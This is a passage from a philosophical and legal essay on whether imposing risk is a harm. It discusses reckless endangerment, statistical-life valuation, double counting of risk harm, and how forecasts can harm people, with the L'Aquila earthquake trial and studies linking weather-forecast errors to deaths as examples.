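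The Court's main remedy was an order giving Italy two years to draw up a plan for the whole area, set up independent monitoring and inform the public about the pollution. It postponed its decision on compensation for the applicants' distress.

### Crimes that need no injury

A prosecutor doesn't need an injured person to bring a case, because the state brings it in its own name. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962, and many states have based their criminal laws on it. The Code makes it a crime to recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. Roughly speaking, people are reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. Courts must presume both recklessness and danger if someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if the person holding the gun believed it was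 unloaded. Shooter would therefore probably be guilty, and the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that Target had lost anything.

Some states require more. Pennsylvania courts, for example, have insisted on an actual danger, so pointing an unloaded gun at someone there isn't reckless endangerment.

A person can be guilty of an attempt without endangering anyone. Under the Code, a person attempts a crime if they intend to commit it and take a substantial step towards it, and the court judges that step by the facts as the person believed them. Beth, who fired a blank at Adam thinking it was a bullet, would be guilty of attempted murder. So would someone who lies in wait with a loaded gun for a victim who has stayed at home.

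Drunk driving laws don't require a bad intention. In almost every American state, it is a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. John would be guilty even if he drove perfectly along an empty road.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff explains such offences by the offender's conduct. In *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), he distinguishes attacks, which aim at harm, from endangerment, in which harm is a possible side effect. Beth's attack fails if she doesn't hurt Adam, but John hasn't failed at anything if he gets home without hitting anyone, because he wasn't trying to. Duff thinks that an attacker shows hostility to the victim and a reckless person shows indifference, and that both can be wrongs even if nobody gets hurt. Placani draws on Duff in arguing that we should judge unfinished acts mainly by the agent's intentions, because people can control what they intend,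 but whether they succeed is "more up to the world than up to the agent".

Drunk driving is harder to explain in this way, because some drivers over the limit may be neither hostile nor indifferent. Duff calls it an "implicit" endangerment offence, since the point of the law is to reduce danger but the prosecutor needn't prove that there was any. A driver who is safe after three drinks might object to being treated as a criminal. Duff answers that drivers are bad judges of their own fitness to drive, and that it is arrogant to exempt oneself from a rule that protects everyone.

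In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, with Stephen Morse, argue that people deserve punishment only for choosing to impose risks that their reasons don't justify. They see no need for a separate category of attacks, since an attacker imposes a risk for an especially bad reason. On their view, how much punishment a person deserves depends on how large they thought the risk was and why they imposed it, not on whether anyone got hurt.

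On this view, Shooter deserves the same punishment whether or not the gun fires. The person lying in wait deserves none yet, because they can still change their mind and haven't done anything they can't take back. Alexander and Ferzan also object to fixed rules that punish people who know they are being safe. But their theory implies that John deserves little or no punishment if he sincerely thinks he drives well after six drinks, because he then believes he is taking only a tiny risk. This result is awkward, because most people would say that his confidence makes things worse.

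Duff thinks results should have some effect on sentences, because a murderer, unlike a failed attacker, has to answer for a death, and because a lighter sentence for the attacker can express relief that the victim survived. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that the attacker did nothing to earn a lighter sentence, since the victim survived by luck. They seem right about what the attacker deserves. Duff has a point if punishment should also convey what happened, but the court could convey this by convicting the attacker of a different crime without reducing the sentence.

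The drafters of the Model Penal Code used both approaches. They graded most attempts as severely as the completed crime, except for attempts at the most serious crimes, including murder. For recklessness, they made the punishment depend much more on the outcome. If Shooter's gun doesn't fire, the offence is a misdemeanour, with at most a year in prison. If it fires and kills Target, the same act can be murder, with a maximum sentence of life, because the Code counts a killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. Relief that Target survived might justify a somewhat shorter sentence, but hardly so large a gap.

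### What each branch requires

The table shows what each branch of the law requires, and whether it could apply to a pure risk.

| Branch of law | What it requires | Could a pure risk be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages in US federal courts | An injury that has already happened, which may include the cost of responding to a substantial risk | No |
| Orders in US federal courts | A substantial risk of injury to the claimant in the near future | In theory, but someone who doesn't know about it can't sue |
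| Compensation under the GDPR | Financial loss, well-founded fear or, in Germany, loss of control over data | Not for fear; perhaps for loss of control |
| The right to life in Europe | A serious and real risk to life that the state knew about and failed to address | Yes, if someone learns of it in time to complain |
| Reckless endangerment | Consciously taking an unjustified risk with someone's life or safety | Yes |
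| Attempts | An intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it | Yes, and there need not be any danger |
| Drunk driving | Driving over the limit | Yes, and there need not be any danger |

Target could get no damages for the risk in a federal court, and an order to stop would be pointless because Shooter never plays again. A jury could still convict Shooter of reckless endangerment. These outcomes don't show whether the game harmed Target. Someone who thinks a pure risk is harmless can accept the conviction, because the crime depends only on what Shooter did. Finkelstein could accept the refusal of damages, since courts may have practical reasons not to compensate every harm.

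## Can risk and injury be measured in one unit and added together?

A jury can convict Shooter without quantifying the danger to Target, but regulators usually need a number because they have to decide whether reducing a risk is worth the cost. The standard measure is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

Adding up each person's chance of dying gives the expected number of deaths. If fumes from a factory give each of a million people a one in 100,000 chance of dying, the expected number is ten (1,000,000 × 1/100,000). Ten is an average, so the actual number could be higher or lower.

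### The price of a small risk

To compare ten expected deaths with the cost of cleaning up the fumes, American agencies multiply the number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life". *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) explains where this value comes from. If people will pay an average of $10 each to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, and the value of a statistical life would be $1 million. Economists use surveys and everyday choices, such as taking a safer job or buying a safer car, to estimate what people will pay.

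The real figures are higher. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the US Department of Health and Human Services' central estimate as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. At the central estimate, avoiding the fumes is worth $141 to each person and preventing the ten expected deaths is worth $141 million, so a rule that cost $100 million would be worthwhile. At the low estimate, it would not be, because preventing the deaths would be worth $66 million.

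The value of a statistical life rises with incomes, because people with more money will pay more for safety. The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and $13.7 million for 2024, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

None of these figures is the price of a particular person's life. Someone who would pay $141 to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death wouldn't agree to certain death for $14.1 million. Guidance on the U.S. Coast Guard's website describes the value as what people will pay to reduce low-level risks, and warns economists not to treat costs and benefits as the only test of whether a rule is justified. Nor can we work out what Target would have wanted for a round of roulette by taking a sixth of $14.1 million, which is $2.35 million.

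### Changes in American practice

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. In an analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It especially criticized estimates that applied a national average to every ton of pollution, although the effect of a ton depends on the weather and how many people live nearby. The agency will still count the tons, but won't price their effects until it is confident in the models.

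In the same analysis, the agency did price the effects on industry, estimating a net saving of $34 million to $87 million between 2025 and 2032, with future amounts discounted at 3% a year. Hubbell and Krupnick object that costs are uncertain too, and that leaving out deaths will lead to rules that are too weak. Hubbell, who led the team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, isn't a neutral critic. But leaving a benefit out of a sum has the same effect as pricing it at zero, and expert panels have repeatedly found that fine particles cause early deaths.

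Researchers outside the agency still make such estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the agency's completed and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission also changed its practice. In 2024, it issued guidance that doubled the value of a statistical life for people under 18 in some of its calculations, to about $26 million. In February 2026, it withdrew the guidance with a notice in the Federal Register (2026) and went back to one value for all ages. The commission found that the evidence came from only four studies, some of them of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando. It also objected that the value of reducing a person's risk would halve on their 18th birthday. In 2024, the commission had considered itself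 free to depart from the White House budget office's guidelines, but it now accepts that a 2025 executive order makes them binding.

Other agencies sometimes take age into account. When a rule adds a known number of years to people's lives, the health department can value each year added instead of each death prevented. Kearsley gets a value of about $611,000 a year by dividing $14.1 million by 23.1, the number of years a 40-year-old can expect to live after discounting later years at 3%. Rules can rank differently under the two units, because saving ten children prevents as many deaths as saving ten people in their eighties but adds far more years of life.

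### When risks are linked

Expected deaths add up correctly whether or not the risks are connected. Suppose Shooter uses dice to decide the fate of two sleepers, and each has a one in six chance of dying. Shooter could do this in several ways:

- **A separate die for each sleeper.** Each dies if their own die shows a one. The chance that exactly one dies is 10/36 and the chance that both do is 1/36, so the expected number of deaths is 10/36 + 2/36, or one third.
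- **One die for both.** Both die if it shows a one. The expected number is 2 × 1/6, which is again one third.
- **One die, with a different number for each.** A one kills one sleeper and a two kills the other, so they can't both die. The expected number is 1/6 + 1/6, still one third.

Mathematicians call this the linearity of expectation. Count each person as 1 if they die and 0 if they don't. The number of deaths is the sum of these ones and zeros, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages:

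E(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) = E(X₁) + E(X₂) + … + E(Xₙ)

This holds even if one person's fate depends on another's.

But very different dangers can have the same expected number of deaths. If the risks from the fumes are independent, about ten people will die. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is about 3.2, and the chance of between 4 and 16 deaths is roughly 96%.

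Now suppose the danger is instead a tank of poison gas that has a one in 100,000 chance of bursting and would kill all million people if it did. The expected number of deaths is still ten, and the price is still $141 million. But ten deaths is not a possible result, because the tank will almost certainly kill nobody, and if it does kill anyone it will kill the whole city. Other hazards, such as a flood that comes without warning, can also strike people together.

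It isn't obvious which danger is worse. The tank could destroy a city along with everyone in it, and that seems to be a further loss beyond a million separate deaths. An analyst could add this loss to the calculation, but a count of deaths leaves it out. On the other hand, the fumes are almost certain to kill somebody, whereas the tank probably never will. (Contractualists who compare complaints one at a time wouldn't add up the deaths in either case.)

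A common defence of expected values is that results average out over many decisions. This is reasonable for the fumes, where the average over even one city is a good guide, but much less convincing for the tank. An agency that approved ten such tanks a year, each for a different city, would wait 10,000 years on average for a disaster. Until then, the total of expected deaths would grow by 100 a year while actual deaths stayed at zero. The two totals would match only over a period far longer than any agency is likely to last.

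Scientific uncertainty can also link people's risks. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that the fumes are harmless and a 50% chance that they give everyone a two in 100,000 risk of death. Each person's risk is still one in 100,000 on the evidence, and the expected number of deaths is still ten. But the actual number will probably be either zero or about 20, because whichever possibility is true is true for everyone.

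This resembles the dispute over fine particles. The EPA doubts its estimates of how many deaths occur where the air already meets the national standard. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that nobody gets hurt, and that nearly all the experts the agency consulted saw no evidence of a safe level. They add that, under White House guidelines, agencies should show the full range of possible results where they can. For the fumes, an agency could report ten expected deaths and add that the true number may well be zero or 20, which would be more honest than reporting ten alone and more useful than giving no number.

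### Identified and statistical lives

Suppose rescuing a miner trapped underground would cost $30 million. Hardly anyone would refuse to pay. But an agency that values a statistical life at $14.1 million would reject a $30 million safety rule that prevented one expected death in the mines. The trapped miner is an identified life, while the life saved by the rule is statistical because nobody knows whose it will be.

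The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling criticises this distinction in *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000). The people the fumes kill will be as real as the trapped miner, and will have families too. Heinzerling thinks that calling them "statistical" makes it easier to permit deaths we would never permit if we knew the victims' names. She also thinks they have the same rights as anyone else.

Economists usually answer that they put a price on small risks, not on lives, and they do arrive at the $141 that way. But when a million people breathe the fumes, the regulator can be almost sure that some will die, even though the risk to each person is small.

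Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, agrees that a risk and the harm it leads to aren't separate things to regulate, and regards them as the same conduct seen at different times. In January, the factory's owner is imposing a small risk on a million people, and by December the same conduct has killed about ten of them.

But Fried suspects that the strong reactions come from the identifiable victims and certain outcomes in the rescue cases philosophers usually use to test their principles. She also doubts that anyone has shown the reactions to be moral rather than emotional. Ordinary regulation has neither feature, and she thinks critics of adding up costs and benefits have offered no workable alternative for it. We can't ban every useful activity that will eventually kill someone, so we need some way to decide which ones to allow.

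Heinzerling seems right that statistical deaths should count as much as identified ones. But that doesn't tell us how much to spend on either, because we could treat miners equally by spending more on safety rules or less on rescues. Names also probably aren't what matter in the rescue, since rescuers would still dig if they knew that somebody was trapped but not who. A better explanation is that the trapped miner faces almost certain death, and economists don't measure the value of a statistical life for risks that large.

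### Is the risk of death a second harm?

In 2003, Adler noticed that agencies often assume that being at risk of death is a harm in addition to death itself. An agency that assumes this might count the ten deaths from the fumes at $141 million, then add $141 for each of the million people exposed, for another $141 million. A rule costing $200 million would then pass, though it would fail if the agency counted only the deaths.

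This would be double counting, which means adding the harm of a risk to the harm of the injury that the same risk produced. The value of a statistical life is already a price for risk, because the agency gets the $14.1 million by adding up what 100,000 people would each pay to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death. If the agency then added a separate amount for the risk, it would count the risk twice.

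If people also dislike being in danger for its own sake, that presumably affects what they will pay for a safer car, so the $141 already includes it and the agency doesn't need to add it separately. We also can't use the figure to decide whether risk is harmful in itself, because it measures how much people will pay but not why.

Adler thinks risk is a separate harm on only one reading of probability. Risk can set back a person's welfare if it means somebody's degree of belief that the person will die, but not if it means how often people in similar circumstances die. Agencies mostly use frequencies. For example, they may decide how strictly to regulate a poison by looking at the risk to the most exposed person. Adler thinks they should stop doing this. Frequencies would still help estimate how many people will die, but on his view a high frequency isn't itself a harm to the people exposed.

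### Two victims with the same injury

Bowen uses double counting to argue against any view on which risk is itself harmful. Suppose Threatener exposes two people to a risk of the same electric shock, with a probability of 0.5 for Victim 1 and 0.25 for Victim 2. If risk is harmful, a greater risk is presumably more harmful, so if neither gets a shock, Victim 1 has suffered more harm, which may sound plausible.

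Now suppose both get the shock. Let the harm of the shock be 100 and the harm of each risk be its expected harm, which is 50 for Victim 1 and 25 for Victim 2. Adding the risk harm to the injury gives 150 for Victim 1 and 125 for Victim 2. But they had the same shock and seem to have suffered the same harm. If compensation depends on harm, Victim 1 should receive more money, which seems odd.

The result is even stranger if nobody is to blame. If lightning injures two hikers equally, we wouldn't say that one suffered more harm because that hiker had been more likely to be struck. Adding risk to injury can also give unequal injuries the same total. An injury of 100 after a 0.2 risk gives a total of 120, and so does an injury of 80 after a 0.5 risk.

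Bowen argues that we still call the victims equally harmed when we are asked explicitly about harm overall, which counts against the suggestion that we are thinking only of the shock and forgetting the risk.

Another response is to make risk harm much smaller. If it were only 1% of the expected harm, the totals would be 100.5 and 100.25, and few people would be confident that such a small difference was wrong. But then the harm to Victim 1, if the shock never came, would be only 0.5, which is too little to explain why it was seriously wrong to expose someone to an even chance of electrocution.

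### Does the injury absorb the risk?

Finkelstein answers that an injury absorbs the risk harm. If neither victim gets a shock, the risks harm them by 50 and 25. If both get a shock, each suffers a harm of 100, with no risk harm added. Placani also accepts this solution.

Bowen has two objections. First, it is hard to see why a risk harm should last only if the injury doesn't happen. Second, the numbers lead to the strange result that the same shock seems to have done more harm to the person who was in less danger. Victim 1 would have suffered a harm of 50 without the shock, so the shock made Victim 1 worse off by only 50 more, while it made Victim 2 worse off by 75.

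A defender could compare risk harm to a deposit. If two people buy the same $100 coat after paying deposits of $50 and $25, they have $50 and $75 left to pay, but each pays $100 in total. Similarly, each victim is worse off by 100 than if Threatener had left them alone, and the smaller figures measure only the harm that remained after the risk.

That makes the arithmetic look less strange, but it doesn't answer the first objection. A deposit counts towards the price because the buyer and seller agreed that it would. We would need a reason why having been in danger counts towards being electrocuted.

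Bowen considers a similar reply based on pre-emption. Pre-emption also occurs in Perry's case of the two fires, where the first fire does harm even though the second would have burned the house down anyway. Risk harm may pre-empt part of the harm of the injury in the same way. Bowen thinks this reply also needs an explanation, and looks for one in two accounts of why risk is harmful.

On the preference view, people want to be safe only because they don't want to get hurt, so perhaps the desire for safety stops mattering separately once they do get hurt. That would explain why an injury absorbs the harm of the risk. But if people want safety only as a means of avoiding injury, being at risk does them no harm in the first place, as with Dan's wish for snow. If they want safety for its own sake, it is unclear why an injury should absorb the loss of it.

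Placani probably can't avoid Bowen's problem by saying that there is only one affront to dignity, whether or not the injury happens. A greater risk is plausibly a greater affront, and the affront is the same size after the shock as before it, so Victim 1 still suffers more overall. Placani might do better to accept this result and give up absorption. If Threatener deliberately exposed Victim 1 to twice the danger, it isn't so strange that Victim 1 suffered a worse affront as well as the same shock. The lightning causes no difficulty either, because it involves no affront to anyone's dignity. But as before, this makes the affront the harm, and not the risk.

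### Replacing the estimate with the result

A simpler way to avoid double counting could be to treat expected harm as an estimate of the harm to come, and replace it with the actual result when we know it. If a builder estimates that a repair will cost $500, the owner doesn't pay that $500 on top of the final bill.

Before Threatener acts, the expected harms are 50 and 25. Afterwards, each victim has suffered either 100 or nothing. The table compares this method with the other two. Its last column gives the total harm if 100 people each face a 0.5 risk and exactly half get the shock.

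| Method | Both get the shock | Neither gets the shock | Total for 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add risk harm to the injury | 150 and 125 | 50 and 25 | 10,000 |
| Injury absorbs risk harm | 100 and 100 | 50 and 25 | 7,500 |
| Result replaces the estimate | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 5,000 |

The expected harm to the 100 people was 5,000 (100 × 0.5 × 100), and only replacement gives that total afterwards. Adding gives twice as much. Absorption also gives too much, because it counts the full harm of every shock plus 50 for each person who escaped.

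A believer in risk harm could say that 5,000 was too low an estimate because it left out the risk harm. But if we include risk harm and still measure it by expected harm, escaping the shock turns out to be as bad as getting it, however small the risk was. Under absorption, a person facing a 0.5 risk suffers 100 if the shock comes and the risk harm, *r*, if it doesn't, so the expected harm is 50 + 0.5*r*. If *r* has to equal the expected harm, then *r* = 50 + 0.5*r*, so *r* is 100. For a 0.25 risk, *r* = 25 + 0.75*r*, which also makes *r* 100.

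So anyone who thinks that risk is harmful in itself needs some other way to measure how harmful it is. They might ask how strongly a person wanted to be safe, or how serious the insult was. Neither measure is a probability multiplied by the size of an injury, so we might not be able to add the result to the harm of a shock.

Replacing the estimate with the result also has a drawback, because it counts the harm to Target, and to the people John drove past, as zero. Finkelstein could fairly object that this assumes only outcomes count as harm, which she denies. The method lets us use expected harm without treating risk as a harm, but it doesn't prove her wrong.

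Replacement also doesn't excuse Shooter. One in six was the right estimate when Shooter pulled the trigger, and it remains the right basis for judging that decision. Bowen mentions a different proposal, on which an injury shows that the probability of injury was 1 all along. By the same reasoning, if no injury occurred, the probability was 0 all along, so there was no risk harm to explain. Replacement doesn't require revising the probability after the fact.

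Doctors can count the deaths in the city, but they may never be able to tell which ones the fumes caused. If they can't, the regulator has to keep using the estimate of ten deaths, which doesn't measure how much harm the risk did to everyone else.

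## How can a forecast harm people or put them at risk?

The regulator's estimate of 10 deaths is a forecast. Suppose the fumes kill 40 people, and the regulator would have closed the factory if the estimate had been 40. The fumes are the direct cause of the deaths, but more people died because the regulator relied on the estimate.

In the most familiar case, someone relies on a forecast that is wrong and is hurt as a result. Accurate forecasts can hurt people too. A patient who learns that they will develop an incurable illness may spend their last healthy years in dread. Some forecasts change what they predict, as when an analyst predicts that a bank will fail and its depositors rush to withdraw their money. People can also use a forecast against those it describes. A government that learns where protests are likely can send in the police beforehand.

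These examples draw on the work of Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, who found very little earlier research on the harms of forecasting. They define forecasting as using past values of something, such as sales or temperature, to estimate its future values. They released their study in November 2024 as *Responsible forecasting* and revised it in March 2025. The International Journal of Forecasting has since accepted a version called *Towards socially responsible forecasting*.

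### Twenty-one interviews

In the March 2025 version, the researchers describe interviews with 21 people who had long experience of forecasting in universities, companies, government bodies and aid organisations. Each interview lasted 40 to 65 minutes. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Rostami-Tabar listed some of the questions, including whether forecasting can cause harm and whether the interviewees knew of published forecasts that had done so.

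To analyse the answers, the first author sorted passages from the transcripts by theme. Separately, the researchers gave the transcripts to Claude 2.1, a language model, and asked it to pick out the harms each person had mentioned, with quotations. They checked every quotation before combining the two sets of results.

They took their four main categories from a framework that Microsoft had published to help people anticipate harm from new technology:

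- Risk of injury, both physical and emotional. One expert mentioned hurricanes that had turned where nobody expected, and another mentioned women who faced unplanned pregnancies because poor forecasts had left clinics short of contraceptives.
- Denial of consequential services, which includes lost opportunities and lost money. Aid may miss the people who most need it, and one expert described billions of dollars' worth of servers that a company bought and never used.
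- Infringement on human rights. One expert knew of people whom others had persecuted or abducted with the help of data about their movements. The researchers also put waste and damage to the environment here.
- Erosion of social and democratic structures. Politicians can use slanted forecasts to sway opinion, and forecasters may overlook poor communities because it is hard to collect data on them.

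Both the first author and the language model had Microsoft's categories before they started, so the study doesn't show that the harms of forecasting fall naturally into these four groups. Some examples fit badly, such as one expert's remark about an earthquake, which the researchers put under "exposure to unhealthy agents". The heading "risk of injury" also combines harm and risk imposition, which philosophers try to keep apart, but this is consistent with the researchers' choice to treat the two as interchangeable for simplicity.

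They provisionally define harm as unjustly or wrongly setting back the interests of a person or group. Several of the examples don't meet that definition. One expert spoke of the distress of going shopping in the evening and finding no strawberries left, but a shop that underestimates the demand for strawberries hasn't wronged anybody.

Interviews like these are a good way to find out what kinds of harm there are, including some a researcher might not have thought of, but they can't show how common or serious each kind is. The researchers chose people for their expertise in forecasting, not at random, and asked them directly about harm. If 15 experts had mentioned wasted stock and only one had mentioned abductions, we couldn't conclude that wasted stock was 15 times as common, and abduction would still be the more serious harm. The researchers also didn't interview people who had gone without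 aid because of a forecast. Those people might have described different harms, though many of them wouldn't know that a forecast had affected them.

### Whose intention, and how accurate?

The researchers also sorted harms by whether anyone intended them and whether the forecast was accurate. Each cell of this table gives one of their examples.

| | Inaccurate forecast | Accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
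| **Harm not intended** | Forecasters misjudge which areas a humanitarian crisis will hit hardest, so aid goes to the wrong places | Forecasters correctly predict a recession, and people cut their spending, which speeds it up |
| **Harm intended** | A forecaster knowingly publishes a false prediction that Covid-19 is fading, so people stop taking precautions | Forecasters predict where families fleeing a war will gather, and hostile forces attack them there |

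The researchers divide the rows by the forecaster's intentions, and they think most cases belong in the top row because forecasters rarely mean to do harm. Their example of the fleeing families doesn't fit its cell, because those forecasters wanted to help and only the attackers intended harm. A better example is one they mention in passing, in which military planners use accurate forecasts to decide when to disrupt an enemy's supplies.

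Accuracy is harder to judge than the grid suggests. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood and the town floods, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because floods should follow about one in ten forecasts like that. Calling it inaccurate would repeat the mistake of the students who marked down the surgeon's decision because the patient had died. With hundreds of 10% forecasts, we can check whether floods follow about 10% of them, but one flood is little evidence either way. A careless forecaster can also be right by luck, so careful and careless forecasters may end up in the same cell. To decide whether a forecaster is to blame, we would need to know how well they used the evidence they had.

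### Forecasts that change what they predict

A recession forecast can also become accurate by raising the risk it describes. Suppose the chance of a recession next year would be 30% if nobody published a forecast, but a famous economist announces that it is 60%. People believe this and save more, shops and factories lose business, and the chance rises to 60%. The forecast is now exactly right, so checking it against the results would reveal no error, but publishing it doubled the risk. On the counterfactual account of harm, this accurate forecast has harmed any worker who loses a job they would have kept without it.

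Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. One expert in the study gave the example of opinion polls. If voters hear that their party is sure to win, some may stay at home, and the party may lose. The poll will then look wrong, although it might have been right if nobody had published it. The expert added that some countries have banned such polls because they might influence voters.

A self-defeating forecast can also be very useful. If scientists predict that an epidemic will kill 50,000 people and the public takes enough precautions to keep deaths to 5,000, the prediction was wrong by a factor of ten but may have saved 45,000 lives. So accuracy is a poor guide to whether publishing a forecast did harm. We have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the forecast, which we can usually only estimate.

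Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest that forecasters are less responsible for harm that they foresee but don't intend, such as a run on a bank. They draw on the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that it is worse to aim at harm than to cause it as a side effect. The principle may help defend an analyst who publishes a warning for the depositors' sake. It can't excuse much by itself, though, since John was wrong to drive home drunk even though he didn't intend to hurt anyone.

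### What happened in L'Aquila

Italian prosecutors charged scientists after an earthquake, but not for failing to predict it, and none of the scientists went to prison. Many people believe otherwise, and one of the experts told the researchers that some forecasters in Italy "were jailed for failing to forecast an earthquake".

Small tremors had been shaking L'Aquila, a city east of Rome, since December 2008. On 31 March 2009, experts from a national commission on major risks met there to discuss them. Before the meeting, Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's Civil Protection Department, spoke by phone to Daniela Stati, a regional official. He told her the message should be to "reassure the people", according to the Italian news agency AGI (2016). Rosen (2014) reports that Bertolaso described the meeting as a "media move" in a wiretapped call.

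The written judgment of L'Aquila's trial court (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012) begins with the charge, which quotes the defendants. They said that a strong earthquake like the one in 1703 was improbable in the short term, though they could not absolutely rule it out. They also said they saw no reason to treat a series of small tremors as a sign that a large earthquake was coming.

The charge also quotes a much less careful statement that there was no danger and that the situation was "favourable" because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. This reasoning was bad because an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so a few months of small tremors can't use up the energy for a large one. Science Chronicle (2016) attributes the reassuring message to Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, and contrasts it with the scientists'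 more cautious assessment. Blitz Quotidiano reports that the draft minutes end with Stati thanking the experts for statements that would let her reassure the public through the media.

At 3.32 in the morning on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck the city. More than 300 people died.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They alleged that the seven had assessed the risk superficially and had given the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. The charge listed 37 deaths and five injuries, a small part of the total. The prosecutors said these victims had stayed indoors solely because of what the defendants had done. IFLScience reports evidence that some victims had planned to leave their homes but changed their minds after hearing De Bernardinis.

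In October 2012, after 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to Physics World, this was two years more than the prosecutors had asked for. Billi faulted the defendants for failing to analyse the threat properly, and stressed that he was not punishing anyone for failing to predict the earthquake. But according to Science Chronicle, he also criticised them for ignoring a 1995 paper that treated a major earthquake in L'Aquila by 2015 as certain. That criticism comes closer to blaming them for not making a prediction, and helps explain why scientists around the world were outraged.

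In November 2014, three appeal judges overturned most of the verdict, acquitting the six scientists and reducing De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. The scientists had remained free throughout the case, according to Rosen. Mackinnon (2014) explains the ruling clearly, but still opens by describing the men as scientists who had faced jail "for failing to predict" an earthquake.

In November 2015, Italy's highest court made the acquittals final. INGV, the national institute of geophysics, summarises the outcome as a finding that the six had committed no crime. INGV isn't a neutral source, since one of the six was its former president, but Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) also reports the acquittals. It adds that the court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. A court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016, so the only person left with a conviction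 was De Bernardinis, an official who had reassured the public and whose sentence was suspended.

Families also sued the Italian government. In 2024, an appeal court refused compensation for the deaths of seven students in the earthquake. According to Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L'AQUILA*, the judges called the students' conduct "incautious". L'Indipendente (2024) quotes their finding that the evidence did not show that the experts, apart from De Bernardinis, had set out to calm the public.

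### How many lives do forecast errors cost?

The courts in L'Aquila had to decide whether a few statements had led to the deaths of particular people. Weather services issue forecasts every day, so economists can measure the effect of errors across a whole population, even though they can't tell which deaths an error caused.

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared official day-ahead temperature forecasts with records of every death in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017. They asked whether more people die when the forecast is wrong, given the actual temperature. For example, if two July days in the same county were equally hot, but forecasters had expected one to be cooler, any extra deaths on that day may be due to the error. The economists also allowed for rainfall, the season, long-term local trends and anything that affected the whole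 country on a given date.

The table shows the number of extra deaths per 100,000 people, over six days, when a forecast was wrong by one more degree Celsius. Temperatures are averages of the day's high and low, so a day above 30°C is very hot. For comparison, about 2.2 people in 100,000 die on an ordinary day.

| Forecast temperature | Each degree too cold | Each degree too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 | **0.013** |
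| 0–15°C | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 15–30°C | **0.013** | 0.002 |
| Above 30°C | **0.073** | 0.002 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest is for very hot days when the forecast was too cool. On such a day, a one-degree error would lead to about 0.7 extra deaths in a county of a million people, an increase of roughly 3% over the number of deaths on an average day.

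Deaths rose when forecasts were too cool, with no offsetting fall when forecasts were too hot, so errors increased deaths on average. The economists estimate that halving the typical size of the errors would save 2,200 lives a year.

A forecast can affect deaths only if people act on it, and the study contains evidence that they do. When forecasters predicted an extra degree on a very hot day, people spent 40 minutes less on leisure, however hot it actually became. They also used slightly more electricity at home. The estimate assumes that no other cause of death tends to coincide with forecast errors. Humid days, for instance, might be both dangerous and hard to forecast, but allowing for humidity, wind and air pollution changed the estimate little.

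The newest estimate is similar. Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, used monthly deaths from 2004 to 2022 and asked American meteorologists how much forecasts would improve. Only 11 gave usable figures, and their middle estimate was that errors would fall by about half by 2100. In today's climate, that improvement would save about 2,000 lives a year. If the country warmed by another 2.7°C, it would save about 1,400 more on hot days alone. The two estimates are only partly independent, because the teams share three members and used much of the same data.

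The estimates compare today's forecasts with better ones, so they don't show that the National Weather Service kills 2,000 people a year. Without forecasts, people might go by the average temperature for the time of year, and the typical error would then be about four times as large. Compared with that, the service saves lives. On the counterfactual account, then, whether its errors harm people depends on whether we compare its forecasts with better ones or with none.

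The deaths also don't show that anyone was careless. The 2026 study found that forecasters do not lean towards mild temperatures in their predictions. But their forecasts for the hottest days have been too cool on average, because a day is more likely to be among the hottest if it was hotter than forecast. An inquiry that looked only at deadly heatwaves would therefore find that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated the heat, even if they had done their jobs perfectly.

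### When does the forecaster impose the risk?

A forecaster imposes a risk on someone if publishing the forecast makes that person more likely to be harmed, even if it doesn't affect the danger itself. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a strong earthquake in L'Aquila that week, and that a resident would have had a 10% chance of dying in it indoors and no chance of dying outdoors. If the resident spent half their nights outside, their risk was 0.05% (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1). If an official persuaded them to sleep indoors every night, their risk would have doubled to 0.1%, although an earthquake was no more likely.

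The objection that the resident chose to stay inside seems harsh if they stayed because an official had told them there was no danger. Reassurance is meant to make people stop worrying and taking precautions, so the official can hardly blame them for doing so. The judges who called the students incautious nevertheless emphasized the students' choice. Galluccio (2014), in *Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale*, treats the link between the experts' conduct and the deaths as "psychological" causation, and discusses how this fits with the idea that people determine their own actions.

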